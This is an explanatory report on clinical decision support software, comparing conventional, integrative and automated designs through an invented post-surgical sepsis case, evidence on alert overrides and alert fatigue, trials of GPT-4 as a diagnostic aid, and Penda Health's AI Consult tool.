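# Conventional, integrative and automated clinical decision support, and what each leaves to the clinician

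## The three designs and the steps of a clinical decision

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives information, advice or decisions about a particular patient's care. Examples include a program that warns that a new prescription will interact with a drug the patient already takes, one that marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, and one that calculates an insulin dose and changes it without asking anyone. Some writers also count printed guidelines, but this narrower definition excludes them because they are the same for every patient.

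Clinical decision support software comes in three designs. Conventional software receives data about a patient and returns a statement for the clinician to consider. Integrative software requests and gathers the data itself, shows the clinician its result and writes it into the patient's record. Automated software makes the decision, and may carry it out, without a clinician taking part in that case. Each design leaves clinicians a different job, and the patient depends on someone noticing when the software is wrong.

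Stand-alone programs date from 1959, and from 1967 developers began to build decision support into hospital information systems. In 1972 de Dombal and colleagues published a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. MYCIN, a program of the mid-1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying hand-written rules, and it could show doctors which rules it had used. Later, INTERNIST-1 and DXplain listed possible diagnoses. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own patterns from past cases, came into wide use much later. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating CDS, treats that shift as a change in the clinician's position as well as in the technique, because doctors often cannot trace the logic of a statistical pattern as they could that of a rule.

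### What a clinician does at each step

For most purposes, a decision about a patient can be divided into five steps: gathering data, interpreting them, choosing what to do, acting, and recording what happened. Software can take over one step while leaving the others as they are.

An invented patient, a woman of 68, is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. The staff worry about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, but its early signs overlap with those of bleeding, dehydration and ordinary recovery from surgery. At two in the morning a nurse finds a temperature of 38.4°C, a pulse of 114 and a blood pressure of 96/54. She also thinks the patient is more confused than she was at supper.

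With no software involved, a junior doctor gathers information at the bedside by examining the abdomen, looking at the fluid in the surgical drain, and sending blood for culture and for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. She then considers whether the findings mean infection or blood loss. She decides to start antibiotics now rather than wait for the results, so she writes the order and the nurse gives the drug. Last, she records her reasoning in the notes, which the day team will read at eight.

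Clinician agency is the ability to choose what to look at, form a judgement, decide, refuse advice and answer for the result. Clinicians exercise it at all five steps, although people tend to look for it only at the third. At the first step, a clinician decides that the drain fluid is worth a look. At the second, the doctor forms her own judgement, and at the third she is free to go against what others (or a program) recommend. The fourth step offers a last chance to stop, for instance when the nurse sees an allergy band on the patient's wrist. At the fifth, the doctor records an account that she will have to defend and that the next doctor will start from.

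Decisional authority, the recognised power to settle a patient's care, is narrower than agency and belongs to the step of choosing. A doctor can keep all of this authority and still lose much of her agency. If she signs an order after reading a conclusion she did not form, drawn from data she did not select, she has formally made the decision but contributed little to it.

Clinicians do not always follow these steps in order. *Theory and Practice of Integrating Machine Learning and Conventional Statistics* describes a similar linear model (data gathering, hypothesis generation, data interpretation, hypothesis evaluation) but notes that experienced clinicians may skip stages and rely on intuition. Doctors also return to earlier steps, as when the junior doctor sees a high lactate and goes back to the bedside with a different question. This report uses the steps to show who did what, not to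 describe how a good doctor thinks.

### The three designs as flows of information

In *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Yu, Beam and Kohane (2018) diagrammed how information flows in each of the three designs, with a fourth diagram for ordinary practice. Braun, Hummel and colleagues use the same division in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* to ask what happens to the clinician's authority. They use "control" to mean, roughly, that people can understand, direct and stop a system well enough to keep that authority.

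In the conventional flow, the algorithm takes in patient data and produces a statement for the clinician, who stands between the software and the patient. Braun and colleagues liken software in this role to a stethoscope or an ultrasound device. The comparison slightly understates how much the software does, because a doctor still has to interpret the sound from a stethoscope, while much of the interpretation is already done when she receives a sepsis score.

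In the conventional design, the nurse and doctor on the surgical ward enter their measurements into the program, which reports that the risk of sepsis is high and suggests considering antibiotics. The doctor weighs this alongside the muddled speech and the look of the drain fluid, neither of which the program received, and decides what to do. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* (2025), a review, describes machine-learning systems of roughly this kind that warn of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results, often hours before the traditional criteria would. It reports high sensitivity in intensive care, meaning that the software misses few cases. Sensitivity does not measure how often the alarm is false, which the doctor needs to know.

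In the integrative design, the algorithm receives patient data without going through the clinician. The software monitors the patient's record overnight, detects the falling blood pressure, requests the lactate test and retrieves the list of current drugs. It then shows the doctor its result and enters a time-stamped note of "suspected sepsis" in the record. She still chooses the treatment, but by the time she arrives, the software has selected the relevant data and an interpretation is already in the patient's notes. If she believes the patient is bleeding, she has to contradict the record, whereas in the conventional design she would simply have recorded that herself.

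In the automated design, software receives the patient's data and returns a decision without a clinician's involvement. For sepsis, this is a hypothetical extreme in which the software diagnoses the patient, orders antibiotics and files its own note. A nurse may still give the antibiotics, but she is carrying out an order that nobody on the ward made, and her remaining agency depends on whether the hospital allows her to question it.

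| Step | Conventional | Integrative | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Nurse and doctor measure, examine and order tests, then supply values to the software | Software reads the record and requests the lactate test; staff may add what they see at the bedside | Software |
| Interpret | Software returns a risk; doctor weighs it against her own reading | Software produces its result first; doctor reviews it | Software |
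| Choose | Doctor | Doctor | Software |
| Act | Doctor orders, nurse gives the drug | Doctor orders, nurse gives the drug | Software issues the order; a pump or a nurse delivers the drug |
| Record | Doctor | Software enters its result; doctor adds to it or corrects it | Software |

Moving from conventional to integrative support mostly changes the top and bottom rows, which concern information, and leaves the choice of treatment with the doctor. A hospital could make this change without anyone feeling that a doctor had lost authority, since formally no doctor would have. Moving from integrative to automated support is a larger change because it affects the choice of treatment itself.

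Some products are close to the boundary between the conventional and integrative designs. A sepsis alert that reads charted vital signs all night is conventional by the definitions above, even though no doctor typed in the data, because it only receives what the record system sends it and returns a statement. The same alert becomes integrative once it can order a blood test and put its finding in the notes, and a hospital might well add those functions in an ordinary software update.

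### Two meanings of "integrative"

In this classification, "integrative" means that the software gathers data and writes to the record. Other people use the word, or related terms, for software that contributes to the clinician's reasoning, a largely unrelated meaning that is easy to confuse with the first.

*Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, uses the looser meaning. Clinicians in those studies often doubted that software could match their expertise, because it lacked information they had, such as bedside observations. The review recommends better integrating clinicians' expertise with the software's output, for example through an interactive tool that lets doctors explore different strategies. It also suggests that a design doctors can customise might help protect their autonomy. None of this requires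 the software to retrieve blood results or access the patient's record.

The stricter meaning doesn't require shared reasoning. A program could collect every data point on the surgical patient and write its conclusion in the notes without giving the doctor anything to reason with. A doctor could also write down her own diagnosis, get a second one from a program that has no access to the record, and compare the two. This is a collaborative workflow, in which the clinician and the software follow a set order, each reasoning about a case before the results are compared.

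Recent software built on language models does both, which makes the distinction less clear. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) describes agents, programs that plan a task and call on other tools to complete it, as "active collaborators" for doctors, and in the same passage says they pull together scattered data and coordinate tasks. Such an agent might be integrative in both senses, or it might mainly fetch information despite being called a collaborator. Telling which requires looking at what it does at each step.

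A third usage is purely technical. *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology* (2026) cites a review of CDS for managing cancer symptoms in which 25.5% of the systems were "EHR-integrated", meaning that they worked with the electronic health record. Most of the systems reviewed followed fixed rules. The label describes the software's connections but gives almost no information about who interprets or who decides.

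### Other scales

The three designs are one way of dividing the field. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed an older one, for automation in general, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. Their model has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can set each one at its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A machine might therefore analyse all the information but take no action, or carry out by itself an action that a person chose. Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A doctor, for example, may now have to check a score that did not exist before.

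Recording has no stage of its own in this model. Medication reconciliation, for example, means establishing what drugs a patient really takes and resolving conflicts between lists. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026) assigns gathering the drug history, spotting discrepancies and resolving them to the first three stages, and places updating the list in the fourth, outside the core task. It seems better to count recording separately when judging what is left to the clinician, since writing to the record is half of what makes a system integrative.

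A different tradition ranks systems by how much of the decision process they cover. *Towards effective clinical decision support systems* turns the four phases of Herbert Simon's theory of decision-making (intelligence, design, choice, implementation) into stages of maturity, each of which must include the earlier ones. On this scale, a program that covered all four phases badly would outrank one that did a single phase well, and a system would earn no credit for deliberately leaving a choice to the doctor.

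Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* summarises a study in which Lyell and colleagues (2021) applied the four stages of automation to real products. They found 49 machine-learning devices that were meant for clinicians and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by February 2020. They classed each device by the highest stage it automated. Four improved the presentation of information, for instance by sharpening a scan. Fourteen analysed information, 29 selected a decision and two implemented an action.

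Lyell and colleagues also scored autonomy on a second scale, based on how device and clinician divided the work. Twenty-three devices were "assistive", meaning that device and clinician overlapped, and the clinician had to confirm the result or kept the final decision. Twelve supplied information that clinicians could use without redoing the work, and only 14 supplied a decision that somebody, or the device itself, could act on directly. So although a majority of the devices selected decisions, at least 15 of those 29 stopped short of deciding on their own. In many cases this was because of a sentence in the approved indications, such as one stating that the clinician "retains the ultimate responsibility" for the diagnosis.

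The field has grown since these counts were made. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) cites a later review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, but that total rests on different criteria and is not directly comparable with the 49. The stages are also hard to tell apart. Two investigators classified the devices independently, and their agreement was excellent on autonomy (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but only 0.7 on the stage of automation. The sepsis case suggests that the stage may depend on the doctor's task, since a flag reading "sepsis" is a decision if she has to diagnose the patient but an interpretation if she has to decide on treatment.

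The American Medical Association (AMA) has its own classes for software because it maintains CPT, the set of codes American doctors use to report their services to payers. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and these classes govern the wording of a growing number of codes. One AI-classified code existed in 2021, and the CPT Editorial Panel has now accepted 43 for the code years 2021 to 2028, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

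The AMA's older wording defines assistive software as detecting relevant data without analysing them, and augmentative software as analysing or quantifying them. Both require a physician to interpret and report. The panel accepted a revision in May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. Under the new text, assistive software provides data without deriving any score or category, while augmentative software derives one, such as a risk score. Only the assistive class still requires, without qualification, that a physician interpret and report. For augmentative software, the AMA expects existing codes to cover the physician's work, such as using a score as part of an ordinary consultation.

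The terminologies conflict over the autonomous class. The AMA uses "automatically" to describe how the algorithm gets from input to output, and separately divides what happens after the output into levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it. At Level II, the software will act, but first allows a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, it starts treatment by itself and continues unless someone stops it, and physicians typically review its performance over many interventions. At any of these levels, the software may or may not gather the data itself.

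Four versions of the sepsis software, placed on each scale by its published definitions, come out as follows.

| What the software does | Design | Highest stage (Parasuraman and colleagues) | AMA class from 2027 | Autonomy (Lyell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a risk score that the doctor must confirm | Conventional | Information analysis | Augmentative | Assistive |
| Fetches results, writes "sepsis" in the record and drafts an order for the doctor to accept or reject | Integrative | Decision selection, or action implementation if a record entry counts as an action | Autonomous, Level I | Assistive |
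| Places the order after ten minutes unless somebody cancels it | Automated, if nobody looks in time | Action implementation | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous decision |
| Starts treatment and adjusts it until somebody intervenes | Automated | Action implementation | Autonomous, Level III | Autonomous decision |

A vendor could truthfully describe the product in the second row as autonomous, assistive or integrative, depending on whose definitions it used. A hospital buyer who heard only that label would learn very little about what the doctor still does.

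### One product, several designs

The designs describe what software does at a given step for a given purpose, so one product can fit more than one design. IDx-DR, a device that Lyell and colleagues examined, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). In general practice it is close to automated. Macquarie University explains that general practitioners can refer a patient on a positive result without interpreting the photograph themselves. A specialist is then responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and may use the same result as one more piece of information.

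Triage software can be advisory for one patient and in effect automated for another. Several of the 49 devices scan new images for signs of stroke or bleeding and notify the radiologist of urgent cases. The radiologist still reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, so a human decision follows within minutes for the patient with the suspected stroke. But a false alarm can push other patients' scans down the list, a delay that no clinician chose. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, therefore ask where imaging software sits in the workflow, since it may order the cases before a clinician looks at them or interpret the images with no clinician review.

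*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare: From Predictive Models to Generative, Multimodal, and Agentic AI* (2026) treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order as different levels of agency, even when one system can do both. It recommends a human check before any step that is risky or hard to reverse, rather than relying on a nominal review at the end. On the surgical ward, that would mean permitting the software to request a lactate test without approval but requiring approval for antibiotics, or at least for the decision to send the patient back to theatre.

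Lyell and colleagues classified devices by the use described in their approvals, but actual use may differ. European law has the same difficulty, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). It uses the manufacturer's intended purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives one, but the software's influence in practice depends on how clinicians use it. A tired doctor who accepts every sepsis recommendation without reading it is using a conventional product almost as an automated one, though no regulator would reclassify the product.

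Four terms describe how clinicians respond to the software's output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. An error of commission means following wrong advice from the software, as when the doctor treats the surgical patient for sepsis because of a false flag while the patient is actually bleeding. An error of omission means missing a problem because the software did not flag it. An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss or depart from the output. Overrides are common. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode from just over 50% to 73% of medication alerts. Those percentages do not distinguish overrides made for a good reason from those made by clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts.

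## Conventional systems that advise the clinician

Drug warnings are among the most widespread forms of conventional decision support, and an example can show how one works from trigger to response. Suppose the surgical patient, now recovering, gets a daily injection of low-molecular-weight heparin to prevent blood clots. A doctor restarts the anticoagulant tablets she took at home and forgets about the injections. Together, the two drugs could make her bleed.

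When the doctor signs the order, the software retrieves the patient's current drugs and applies a rule that warns the prescriber if a patient on heparin receives an order for an oral anticoagulant. The hospital hides warnings below a chosen severity, but this pair is above it, so a message appears that names both drugs and the danger. The doctor can accept the advice and cancel the oral anticoagulant, or override it, perhaps because he plans to stop the heparin that evening.

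Other systems start from a query, as when a doctor fills in a risk calculator. Some systems use a learned model instead of a rule. The model typically produces a number, such as a 23% risk of sepsis, and the vendor or the hospital chooses in advance the threshold at which an alert appears.

A doctor who disagrees with a rule can usually say what is wrong with it, while one who disagrees with a learned model can often only point to what she knows about the patient. A traditional score such as CURB-65, which grades the severity of pneumonia, combines a few familiar variables by arithmetic a doctor can do in her head. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* that she can therefore see when a patient falls outside its assumptions. She cannot check a learned model this way. Some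 products explain which inputs moved the score, but Saleem and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can raise a doctor's confidence whether or not the prediction is sound.

### Alerts that interrupt and tools the clinician consults

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) analysed 129 controlled trials in their meta-analysis, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. They call a system interruptive if the user must acknowledge it or press a key before doing anything else. "Push" systems show their full content unasked, while "pull" systems have to be opened by the user. A sepsis banner along the top of the record is push but does not interrupt. Of the trials, 94 tested push systems and 59 tested interruptive ones. In 33, the message was likely to appear when it was unrelated to the task in hand, which Kwan and colleagues call an ambush. An example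 is a vaccination prompt that opens with the patient's record at every visit.

Pull systems include calculators, programs that list possible diagnoses, and chatbots into which a doctor types the case. They interrupt nobody, but they help only a doctor who already suspects that she needs help. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), diagnostic programs have had less influence than other kinds of support, partly because doctors had to enter the data by hand. Chatbots make this easier because they accept ordinary sentences, but the doctor still chooses what to include. If the junior doctor on the surgical ward types in the temperature, pulse and blood pressure but leaves out the drain fluid, the chatbot's answer will not take the fluid into account.

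An alert has the opposite strengths. It reaches the doctor who suspected nothing, and it also interrupts all the doctors who already knew.

Clinicians who can ignore decision support often do. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies of voluntary systems, which clinicians either had to open themselves or could ignore when they appeared. Clinicians used the systems on 34.2% of possible occasions (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%), but results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one product. Use was higher where developers had checked beforehand that the necessary patient data existed and were of good quality, and where they had dealt with other obstacles to the change they wanted, such as the cost of a drug. Another 388 studies would have qualified for the review but did not report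 how often clinicians used the software.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition that the software is designed to detect. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 16 of them. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
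| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or about 14%, are correct. The share is this low, despite the software's 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because only 20 of the 1,000 patients have the condition. If 200 had it, the same software would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two-thirds would be correct. A product that performed well in intensive care, where sepsis is common, can therefore produce a higher share of false alerts on an ordinary ward, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

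Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases the number of missed patients. Suppose a stricter setting has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. It yields 12 true alerts and about 29 false ones, so 29% of alerts are correct, but it misses eight patients where the looser setting missed four. Real models can miss a much larger share. Saleem and colleagues list one, tested on past records from two Australian emergency departments, with a specificity of 98.1% and a sensitivity of 10.8%. It would seldom raise a false alarm, but it would miss about nine in ten of the patients it was meant to find. Whether sparing the staff 69 false alarms justifies missing four more patients is a clinical judgement, and the person who sets the threshold makes it on behalf of every doctor who uses the system.

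A doctor who investigated all 114 alerts at the first setting and judged every one correctly would override 98 of them, or 86%. A doctor who dismissed 86% of the alerts without reading them would have the same override rate but would, on average, dismiss about 14 of the 16 true alerts.

### How good judgement becomes alert fatigue

The careful doctor can also become careless. If the alerts in the example arrive in random order, the chance that any given ten in a row are all false is about 22%, so most doctors on a busy ward will have such a run sooner or later. After ten false alarms, a doctor can reasonably expect an eleventh and spend less time checking it. She saves time and usually sees no harm, because most of the alerts she skims are false. This decline in attention, caused by the number of alerts and their low relevance, is called alert fatigue. The idea comes from "alarm fatigue"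 in aviation and nuclear power, according to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, a study of less intrusive alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two mechanisms that might cause alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which the amount and complexity of the work, and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, exceed what the clinician can manage. The other is desensitisation, in which she stops responding to an alert because she has seen it so often. A hospital could relieve overload by cutting the total number of alerts, but to address desensitisation it would need to find the alerts that keep recurring.

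Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart. One had opened it "with a very specific goal" and did not see updating the patient's resuscitation status as a priority at that moment. Some participants said that poor alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts, so a hospital that surveyed its staff only about fatigue might wrongly conclude that the alerts were working well for them.

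### Override rates in practice

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found that average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies of alerts at the time of prescribing. Reviewers in many of these studies, mostly pharmacists and physicians, judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. They judged most overrides of allergy warnings appropriate (63.4% to 100%), and a common reason was that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For drug interaction warnings, the range was 0% to 95%.

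This range is hard to interpret. Two of the studies were in intensive care units and overlapped in the second half of 2016, yet reviewers judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate in one and 82% appropriate in the other. Either the units had very different alerts or the reviewers had very different standards. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently.

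The word "override" can be misleading, because it can include cases where the physician says they will follow the alert's recommendation. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina during 2020. Physicians overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). So in about 60% of cases, physicians said they would follow the recommendation, but the system recorded an override because the prescription went ahead. These figures don't show how many physicians did monitor the patient, which is also important.

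*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3.2% of them, which suggests that prescribers usually had good reason to override. The pairing of a newer oral anticoagulant with low-molecular-weight heparin, the same kind of pair as in the example above, accounted for 49.8% of all the alerts, so refining a single rule might have removed many of them. The software generated false alerts partly because it searched for overlapping drugs over too long a period, and partly because it ignored patient data such as the QTc interval, a measurement from the heart tracing that shows whether some drug combinations are dangerous.

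But some overrides are plainly bad. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices where alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts, far more than in either hospital. The researchers reviewed a sample of 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at increased risk of harm, including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to some drug combinations. The inappropriate share may be lower among clinicians in general, since the sample came only from the heaviest overriders. Still, five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase.

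### Effects on care

Kwan and colleagues found that decision support slightly increases the share of patients who receive the care it recommends. They pooled 122 trials, with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians, and found that this share rose by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so with the software the figure would be about 45%. Using only the best result from each trial raised the gain to 8.5 points.

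Patients' health changed even less. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as reaching a blood pressure target, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points (interquartile range −0.7 to 1.9). One reason may be that many recommendations are only loosely connected to patients' health. Kwan and colleagues think, though, that even a small rise in vaccination or cancer screening is worth having across a population.

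A quarter of the trials reported gains well above the average, from 10 to 62 points. Effects were larger in paediatrics and where few patients were already receiving the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. A hospital therefore cannot predict from this literature whether a new alert will produce a small gain or a large one.

The meta-analysis can show only a limited amount about newer tools. Its search ended in August 2019, and it excluded specialised diagnostic systems and any program separate from the health record, so it mainly covers reminders and prescribing prompts. Kwan and colleagues still expect their result to apply to artificial intelligence. They argue that even a very good algorithm's output reaches the doctor as an alert, and that the usual small effect of alerts will limit its benefit. This seems right for a sepsis model that sends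 the same sort of pop-up as everything else, but less certain for a model so accurate that doctors come to treat its alerts differently.

The evidence for such models is still thin in emergency medicine, where they ought to be especially useful. Saleem and colleagues found 23 studies published up to February 2025, of which 20 reported some real-world evaluation. Of these 20, only eight tested the software live or prospectively, and seven relied entirely on old records. Successful adoption was more consistently associated with connection to the health record, fit with the way the department worked, and clinician involvement than with the accuracy of the algorithm alone.

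Emergency and intensive care staff may also be least willing to trust software for the patients who most need quick decisions. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in one American health system. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% said so both for critically ill patients in intensive care and for emergency patients without a diagnosis. The sample was small and the questions were hypothetical, so clinicians could respond quite differently to a live alert.

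### A language model as a diagnostic aid

Chatbots based on large language models revived the diagnostic program that a doctor chooses to consult. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran an early randomized trial of one, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they recruited 50 American physicians, 26 attendings (fully trained doctors) and 24 residents, mostly in internal medicine. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through the commercial ChatGPT service. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, which were drawn from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

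For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the physician was in. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better with the chatbot. Physicians with the chatbot spent somewhat less time on each case, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

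Goh and colleagues also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times. Its median score was 92%, and its estimated advantage over the physicians who had only the usual sources was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The physicians in the chatbot group did hardly better than colleagues without it, even though the chatbot alone could outscore them.

The researchers' main explanation is the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. They had refined theirs over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own without training, and nine of the 25 in the chatbot group had used such a tool at most once before. Alternatively, the physicians may have seen good suggestions and not believed them. The two explanations call for different remedies, but the scores cannot distinguish between them.

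The 92% also needs careful interpretation, because each case contained a history, an examination and test results that a clinician had already collected and written down, which is a large part of diagnosing a real patient. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* describes a test of 21 models on 29 written cases in which every model failed more than 80% of the time at listing the possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final one. However, EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports a later study in which one model, working alone, did better than physicians on several kinds of case, including evaluations from an emergency department.

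Later trials have also reported better results for doctors working with a model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, which had 70 clinicians and a set order for comparing the clinician's opinion with the model's, those working with the model averaged 82% to 85%, against 75% with traditional resources, while the model alone scored 90%. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found a benefit for users at the start of their training. Goh and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a finding about giving doctors a 2023 chatbot without instructions, which is roughly what many hospitals were doing at the time.

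### What the clinician keeps, and the price

Conventional systems leave more to the clinician than the other two designs, because she still chooses the data and makes the decision. Staff seem to see it that way too. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reviews studies in which nurses and doctors regarded sepsis alerts as an addition to their own work and considered themselves responsible for the decision.

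An alert partly directs the clinician's attention. A sepsis alert suggests a diagnosis to the junior doctor before she has seen the patient, so she may give less weight to other signs, such as blood in the drain. Researchers have measured this effect by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. An alert can also change the order in which she sees her patients, much as triage software changes the order in which scans are read.

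The software can also set the default. Kwan and colleagues compared trials with and without each of 18 design features. Effects were 4.8 points larger when systems made users record a reason for refusing, and 4.4 points larger when users could carry out the recommendation from within the message. With 18 comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance, and the result for recording a reason was only just significant. If the differences are real, they are a little uncomfortable, because these features make advice harder to refuse or easier to accept without improving it.

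Clinicians appear to notice which option an alert makes the default. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid, and 10 preferred the version that had them opt in to the change. The versions also differed in wording, so the default may not have been the only reason for their preference.

The argument for conventional support rests on this freedom to refuse. Everyone on the ward knows who made the decision, and a false alert does little damage if the doctor checks it, since she can dismiss it with a click. Staff can therefore use software that is wrong most of the time, as in the worked example, and still find some patients they would have missed. A doctor who worries about the legal risk of departing from written advice may feel less free to refuse it, but she still has the authority to do so.

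However, clinicians can refuse correct advice as easily as incorrect advice, which is the argument against these systems. Some of the 158 inappropriate overrides in primary care presumably took one click each, and the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial left most of the model's advantage unused. Someone who believes that software now reasons better than the average doctor will think that letting doctors ignore it deprives patients of benefits they could have had.

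The benefit of making doctors follow alerts depends on whether the advice they refuse is correct, which varies from one alert to another. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides in the teaching hospital rarely wanted anything changed, so pressing its prescribers to comply would have achieved little beyond cancelling more prescriptions. In the worked example, requiring doctors to act on every alert would mean treating 98 patients unnecessarily to reach 16 who need it. A hospital with alerts like those would do better to improve their accuracy before making them harder to override.

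## Integrative systems that gather data and write to the record

Integrative software can request missing data itself, so its conclusions may be more accurate than those of conventional software, and staff have less data to collect and type in. However, the doctor then judges the case from evidence she did not choose.

### How the software builds a case

An integrative system reads the record or questions the patient, determines what other data it needs, interprets the data it has, drafts a note or an order, and sends the draft to someone for approval. A new result can start the process again.

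An integrative system on a surgical ward starts with the patient's vital signs, drug list and recent notes. If a nurse has noticed that the patient seems confused but hasn't yet charted it, the system works without that finding. The doctor who later reads the system's list of findings may not realise that it covers only what staff had charted.

The software then requests a lactate test because its leading explanation is sepsis. If that explanation had been bleeding, it might have requested a blood count and prompted the nurse to check the drain. The doctor can see which tests the software chose, but not which ones it passed over. Gaps in the note are also hard to interpret. If there is no entry about blood in the drain, the fluid may have been clear, or nobody may have looked.

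When the software interprets the data, it can underweight or mistakenly omit a finding that doesn't fit well with sepsis. The draft's wording also matters. "Suspected sepsis with low blood pressure" and "low blood pressure two days after bowel surgery, cause unclear" describe the same patient, but would lead the next doctor to approach the case differently.

Finally, the doctor receives a finished note and an order for antibiotics. If she had started at the bedside, she would have had to ask what could explain the findings. With a draft in front of her, she is more likely to ask whether it is acceptable, which is easier to answer with a yes. She may well catch a wrong dose, because it is on the page. But if nobody asked the patient a question, she has to think of it herself and go back to the patient for the answer, which uses up the time the draft saved.

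### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's AI Consult software checks the officers' work during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its first large study.

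Strictly speaking, AI Consult is conventional, because it returns a comment and the clinician writes the record. But it covers the early steps of the integrative loop. It reads every visit without a query, and its alerts for missing vital signs are in effect requests for data. The software therefore influences which evidence the clinician collects.

Each time the clinician finishes a section of the record and moves on, the system sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a message that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she does not have to change her decision.

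Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version worked only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. At first the software also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the history, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold for how complete a history should be. In setting that threshold, the developers decided for every clinician in the network which unasked questions were worth an interruption.

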